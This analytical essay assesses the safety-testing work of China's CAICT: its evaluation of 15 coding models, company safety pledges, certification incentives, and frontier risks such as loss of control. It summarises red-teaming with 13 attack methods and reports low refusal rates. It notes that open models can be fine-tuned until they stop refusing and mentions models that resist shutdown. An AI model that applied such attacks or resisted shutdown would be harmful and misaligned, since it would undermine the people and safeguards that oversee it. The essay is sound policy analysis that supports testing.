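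CAICT partly answers these objections by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control as capabilities advance, despite its medium-low ranking. This is a better position than the label suggests, because it is possible to work mostly on smaller risks and still prepare for a large one. But that preparation requires knowing what would count as a warning, and models are improving so quickly that a ranking from November 2025 needs regular revision. The 2024 report already told companies to re-examine their priorities because a low-priority risk can become a high one. For frontier risks, the January 2026 report advises developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties deployment to a model's risk level. CAICT could likewise name the test results that would move loss of control up its own ranking.

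There is a little evidence of preparation later in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of a scientific meeting held that May, lists Liu Bo of CAICT among its contributors. Its purpose is to increase investment in safety research so that it keeps up with AI's capabilities. Liu's contribution puts CAICT in the discussion about what the research should be, though it doesn't commit the institute to a budget.

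### Fifteen coding models

CAICT has done much more on cyberattacks. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 open-source coding models, and it published the full results with the November report. ChinAI counts nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek.

The evaluation covered malfunction, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. Its three kinds of task were writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. CAICT says the benchmark's coding test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. Its testers turned fragments of real open-source projects into risky samples and used 13 attack methods to produce malicious instructions.

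CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. AI Safety in China gives the main figures:

- When the task was to write code from a description, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- They resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time, so they failed to resist in nearly half the cases.

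The 9.5% could be the share of all outputs that were ready to use, or the share of only the working attack code, which would be about 3% of all attempts. A comparison group would also help, because some attack code is easy to find online and a non-expert with a search engine might have managed some of these tasks. Most of the published results are anonymous, so a business choosing among the 15 models can't use them to avoid the worst.

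Still, this is CAICT's most convincing work on a frontier risk. It grew out of ordinary security testing and uses the same disguised prompts that CAICT uses to check for forbidden content. CAICT warned that coding models could make cyberattacks autonomous and large in scale, a danger that Western laboratories also treat as severe. Testers can run code to see whether it works, which is firmer evidence than a judgement about whether an answer sounds harmful.

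The evaluation has two limits as a frontier test. First, it measured code written on request, whereas an autonomous attack requires an agent that finds a target, gets in and moves from one machine to the next. PACEbench, from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, already tested for that by putting models in networks with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. Second, the models are open, so anyone who downloads one can train it further until it stops refusing. For a determined attacker, the refusal rates therefore matter less than how good the code is.

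CAICT again included coding models in its 2026 evaluations, scheduled for June and July. The evaluations also include an "AI coding autonomy rate assessment", which, judging by its name, may measure how much of a programming job AI completes without human help. CAICT lists it under infrastructure, so it may be meant to measure productivity, but the result would also help anyone trying to judge how close models are to running an attack alone.

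### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The November report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called this omission surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed the importance of these risks in public. The subject wasn't politically off limits, since three days later China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

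CAICT was still concerned about these weapons. It listed them as a threat to all humanity in 2024, and in January 2026 it mentioned honeypot tests that look for hidden abilities in chemistry and biology. The omission seems to reflect a gap between what CAICT's leaders consider important and what its testers are equipped to measure. A coding evaluation needs programmers and an isolated computer to run the code. A biological evaluation needs specialists to judge the answers, because following instructions for a pathogen to check them would be unsafe. It probably also needs rules about who may see the questions.

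## How CAICT expects its work to make AI safer, and whether the reasoning holds

CAICT's documents do not state a theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. But a reader can reconstruct one from its reports, pledges and test announcements. It has four premises:

1. Companies can respond to new dangers faster than lawmakers can.
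2. Tests and certificates lead companies to fix their faults.
3. Voluntary pledges harden into norms and standards.
4. Institutions built for present harms can take on frontier risk in time.

CAICT argues for some of these at length but mostly takes the last for granted, although its work on the most severe risks depends on it.

### Why CAICT starts with companies

In December 2024, CAICT gave three reasons why industry should do more to manage AI risk. One was that lawmaking is slow because it has to be careful. While governments were working out what to do about language models, developers had moved on to agents and robots. Another was that AI products spread to countries where a regulator has no authority. A government can easily write rules for an open-source model, but it will struggle to enforce them once people in other countries have copies. Industry bodies can at least run joint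 tests with their foreign counterparts. The third was that one AI product may combine data, models, hardware and software from several companies, which can coordinate with each other better than a regulator can coordinate them.

In January 2026, CAICT turned this into a framework for companies, with management and technical measures at each stage of a system's life. These are some of the main ones:

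| Stage | Management | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Decide how much risk is acceptable and assess likely effects at the start of a project | Clean the training data, train the model to prefer safe answers, attack it to find weaknesses |
| Deployment | Test the whole set-up before launch, and run sensitive applications on local machines | Scan the software for holes, audit the code, filter what goes in and out |
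| Use | Build risk checks into ordinary business processes | Restrict access, watermark outputs, watch for faults and for users who become emotionally dependent |

Companies already do many of these things. CAICT's examples include a Tencent tool that scans AI software for known weaknesses and a filter at the Postal Savings Bank of China that checks both customers' questions and the chatbot's answers. Companies can evidently act without waiting for a law, though they have their own reasons to take these measures, such as preventing a chatbot from insulting customers.

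The argument from speed is weaker in China than in most places. The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies may also choose not to act quickly even when they can. CAICT's 2024 report cites a warning from an international group of experts that developers under competitive pressure may neglect risk management and release harmful products. Its 2026 report adds that in large companies, a single department with little power over the others is often responsible for AI safety.

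CAICT could reply that it wants industry rules to work alongside regulation, not replace it, and the case of AI agents supports this. In 2024, CAICT named agents as a field where governance was struggling to keep up. The authorities approved work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agent applications only 19 months later, in July 2026, according to a weekly digest from China's national engineering research centre for industrial control security. The standard still had to be written. In the same week, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law.

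The safety of the most capable models depends mostly on companies' own efforts. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. CAICT is therefore probably right that companies can act first, but it needs to explain why they would when safety costs them money.

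### Certificates and anonymous results

CAICT expects its work to make AI safer partly through commercial incentives. For the first evaluation round of 2026, companies were to register their models, and CAICT would test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that do badly learn about faults before attackers find them, and those that do well can show the results to their customers.

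Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay away. In a hypothetical market of 20 companies that sell coding models, 12 register and nine earn a certificate. If CAICT doesn't name the failures, a customer sees 11 companies without a certificate and can't tell that three failed and eight never registered. Failing then does a company little more harm than staying away.

CAICT has mostly withheld names, as it did in the 2025 coding evaluation, but there is a reasonable case for anonymity. Companies are more likely to submit their models if bad results stay private, and their engineers can fix faults without the public knowing. CAICT's benchmark has also outlasted others. When Jeffrey Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI in 2025, SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024 and Flames had not changed since December 2023, while CAICT was publishing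 new results every quarter. Ding later said one reason was CAICT's work with the AIIA, which brings companies in. He did not show that anonymity kept them there, but a benchmark that publicly named companies with bad results would probably have fewer participants.

The larger gap is the lack of evidence that developers fix the problems CAICT's tests find. The rates CAICT publishes are mostly single measurements. To show that testing makes models safer, it would have to test a model, give the developer time to work on it, and test it again with new questions. It could protect participants by publishing the results without company names, reporting for example that model A gave harmful answers to 12% of attacks in June and 4% in December. A comparison with models that CAICT had not tested would be better still, because developers might have improved the tested models anyway.

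CAICT can download and test open-source models without the developer's help, so voluntary entry matters less for them. But the developer can't fix copies already downloaded, so a fault found after release may remain in those copies for years.

CAICT can also reach companies that never register, because it runs a database of AI vulnerabilities and has set up a process for security firms and independent hackers to report them. This is closer to ordinary cybersecurity, where people understand well how a report leads to a repair. But CAICT concedes that the industry has no agreed process for reporting, assessing and fixing AI risks, and that some problems keep spreading because companies fix them late or incompletely.

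### Pledges with no stopping point

CAICT drafted its AI Safety Commitments for companies in 2024 and published them through the AIIA that December. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six pledges:

- Set up a safety team with a named leader, define "risk baselines", manage risk throughout a system's life, and take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models.
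- Red-team models before releasing or updating them.
- Protect training data from tampering, and business and user data from leaks.
- Secure the hardware and software that models run on, and prepare for emergencies.
- Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- Research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

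Seventeen companies initially signed the six pledges, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, and 22 had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of what they were doing, such as how they organised their safety teams and red-teamed their models. They averaged fewer than three examples each for six pledges, and presumably picked ones that reflected well on them. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that testing could help ensure the disclosures were true, but described this as future work.

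Still, there is precedent for taking such pledges seriously. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced a joint industry pledge. These became a foundation for China's 2021 and 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which could turn a general promise to have a safety team into specific requirements.

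But the precedent concerns problems the government already wanted to control. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes both affect what people see online, and officials would probably have regulated them without a pledge. The precedent is weaker evidence about whether a promise on frontier safety would become law when the government also wants rapid growth from AI.

It also matters which voluntary commitments would become binding. In July 2025 CAICT led the launch of an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, and included the full text in its launch notice. The obvious comparison for both the original and expanded versions is the pledge that companies made at the Seoul summit, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

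| | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines set by each company | The same | Thresholds for intolerable severe risk, with reasons and examples |
| If risk stays above the limit | No duty to halt | No duty to halt | No development or deployment |
| Red-teaming | Before release or update | Before release or update | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats |
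| Open-source releases | Suitable safety measures | Suitable safety measures | No separate pledge |
| Frontier research | Bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in high-risk settings | Risks to society from frontier models |

Neither Chinese text requires a company to take any specific action when a model falls short of a baseline, though a company could choose to treat the baseline as a threshold. A company could red-team a model, find that it helps people make weapons, record the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments, as long as it had some procedure for dealing with risk.

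CAICT evidently knew of the alternative, since its December 2024 report describes the Seoul companies' promise to pause. The report also advises companies to postpone or cancel deployment when a high-priority risk would seriously affect an application and they can't reduce it soon. The pledges CAICT published the same month don't include that advice. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. He also notes that the Chinese text covers data and infrastructure security more thoroughly than the Seoul one.

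The 2025 revision added a seventh pledge, on international cooperation and on teaching people to use AI. CAICT presented the revision as stronger on frontier risk, and so did Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although they thought the change was slight. That description is fair for misuse, but the revision is weaker on loss of control because it dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Six months later CAICT was writing about models that resist shutdown, but its pledge contained nothing specific about them.

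Elmgren and colleagues also thought it significant that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented below their article that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had disclosed its safety measures that same month. The reader's argument is stronger. The text names the members of a research network as its initiators, and CAICT lists only research institutions as presenting it, so DeepSeek's absence shows very little.

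The stronger Seoul text did not guarantee stronger behaviour either. Its signatories choose their own thresholds, and nobody can force them to stop. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, yet Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul ones and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Outsiders could judge this because the Seoul companies had made a definite promise to publish a safety framework with thresholds. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to set "realistic" baselines.

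### From present harms to frontier risk

CAICT has begun to extend its work with its coding evaluation and the benchmark's frontier dimension, which is the best evidence that it can. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of the network's leaders.

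A document from CnAISDA's launch in Paris in February 2025 calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. CAICT's company pledges lack limits of this kind. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who reproduce the document in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expect the association to matter mainly by giving its members more influence. They also take the Chinese commitments as a sign that foreign safety ideas can spread through domestic institutions. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new Chinese roadmap for technical standards.

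In 2025, though, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. It was still active in July 2026, when it held a private meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Such meetings may help testers agree on methods, but other organisations still have to run the tests.

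CAICT's tests cover only part of what is needed, since its 2025 and 2026 reports contain none of its own results on biological weapons, self-copying or autonomous attacks. Singer and colleagues add that the nature and quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members are sometimes unclear.

Shanghai AI Lab, another member, has gone further. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that used the British institute's software. This helps CAICT's case more than it hurts it, because CAICT could take methods from the lab instead of inventing every test, and use its links with industry to get companies to run them. It is unclear whether it will. Elmgren and colleagues concluded in October that China's safety institutions, including CnAISDA, had so far done little of substance about global-scale risks. The same three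 people wrote the hopeful account from June 2025, but the two are compatible, since the June account is mainly about who has gained influence and the October one is mainly about what they have done with it.

The words "in time" are the hardest part of the premise to defend. CAICT took a year and a half from launching its benchmark to making frontier risk a separate category, which is respectable for an institute but slow compared with the pace of model development. Its tests also come too late for the worst dangers. A hospital can switch off a chatbot that fails an evaluation, but nobody can recall an open-source model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, so testers would have to see it before release. CAICT's 2026 report describes the American evaluator METR doing this with Anthropic and OpenAI, but CAICT's own pledges leave testing before release to the companies.

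Certification also has an incentive problem that better tests would not solve. A certificate works when the buyer is the one at risk. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, but it gains almost nothing from choosing one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because the victims would be other people. A developer has even less reason to let testers find out how dangerous its model could be with the safeguards removed, since an alarming result would not help sell the model.

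China has already dealt with a similar problem in content security. Few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects, but companies spend heavily on this because they can't launch without passing the government's review. Frontier testing probably needs the same kind of government backing, at least for the most capable models. CAICT could supply the methods and experienced testers, but it can't block a launch, so a regulator would have to make companies use them.
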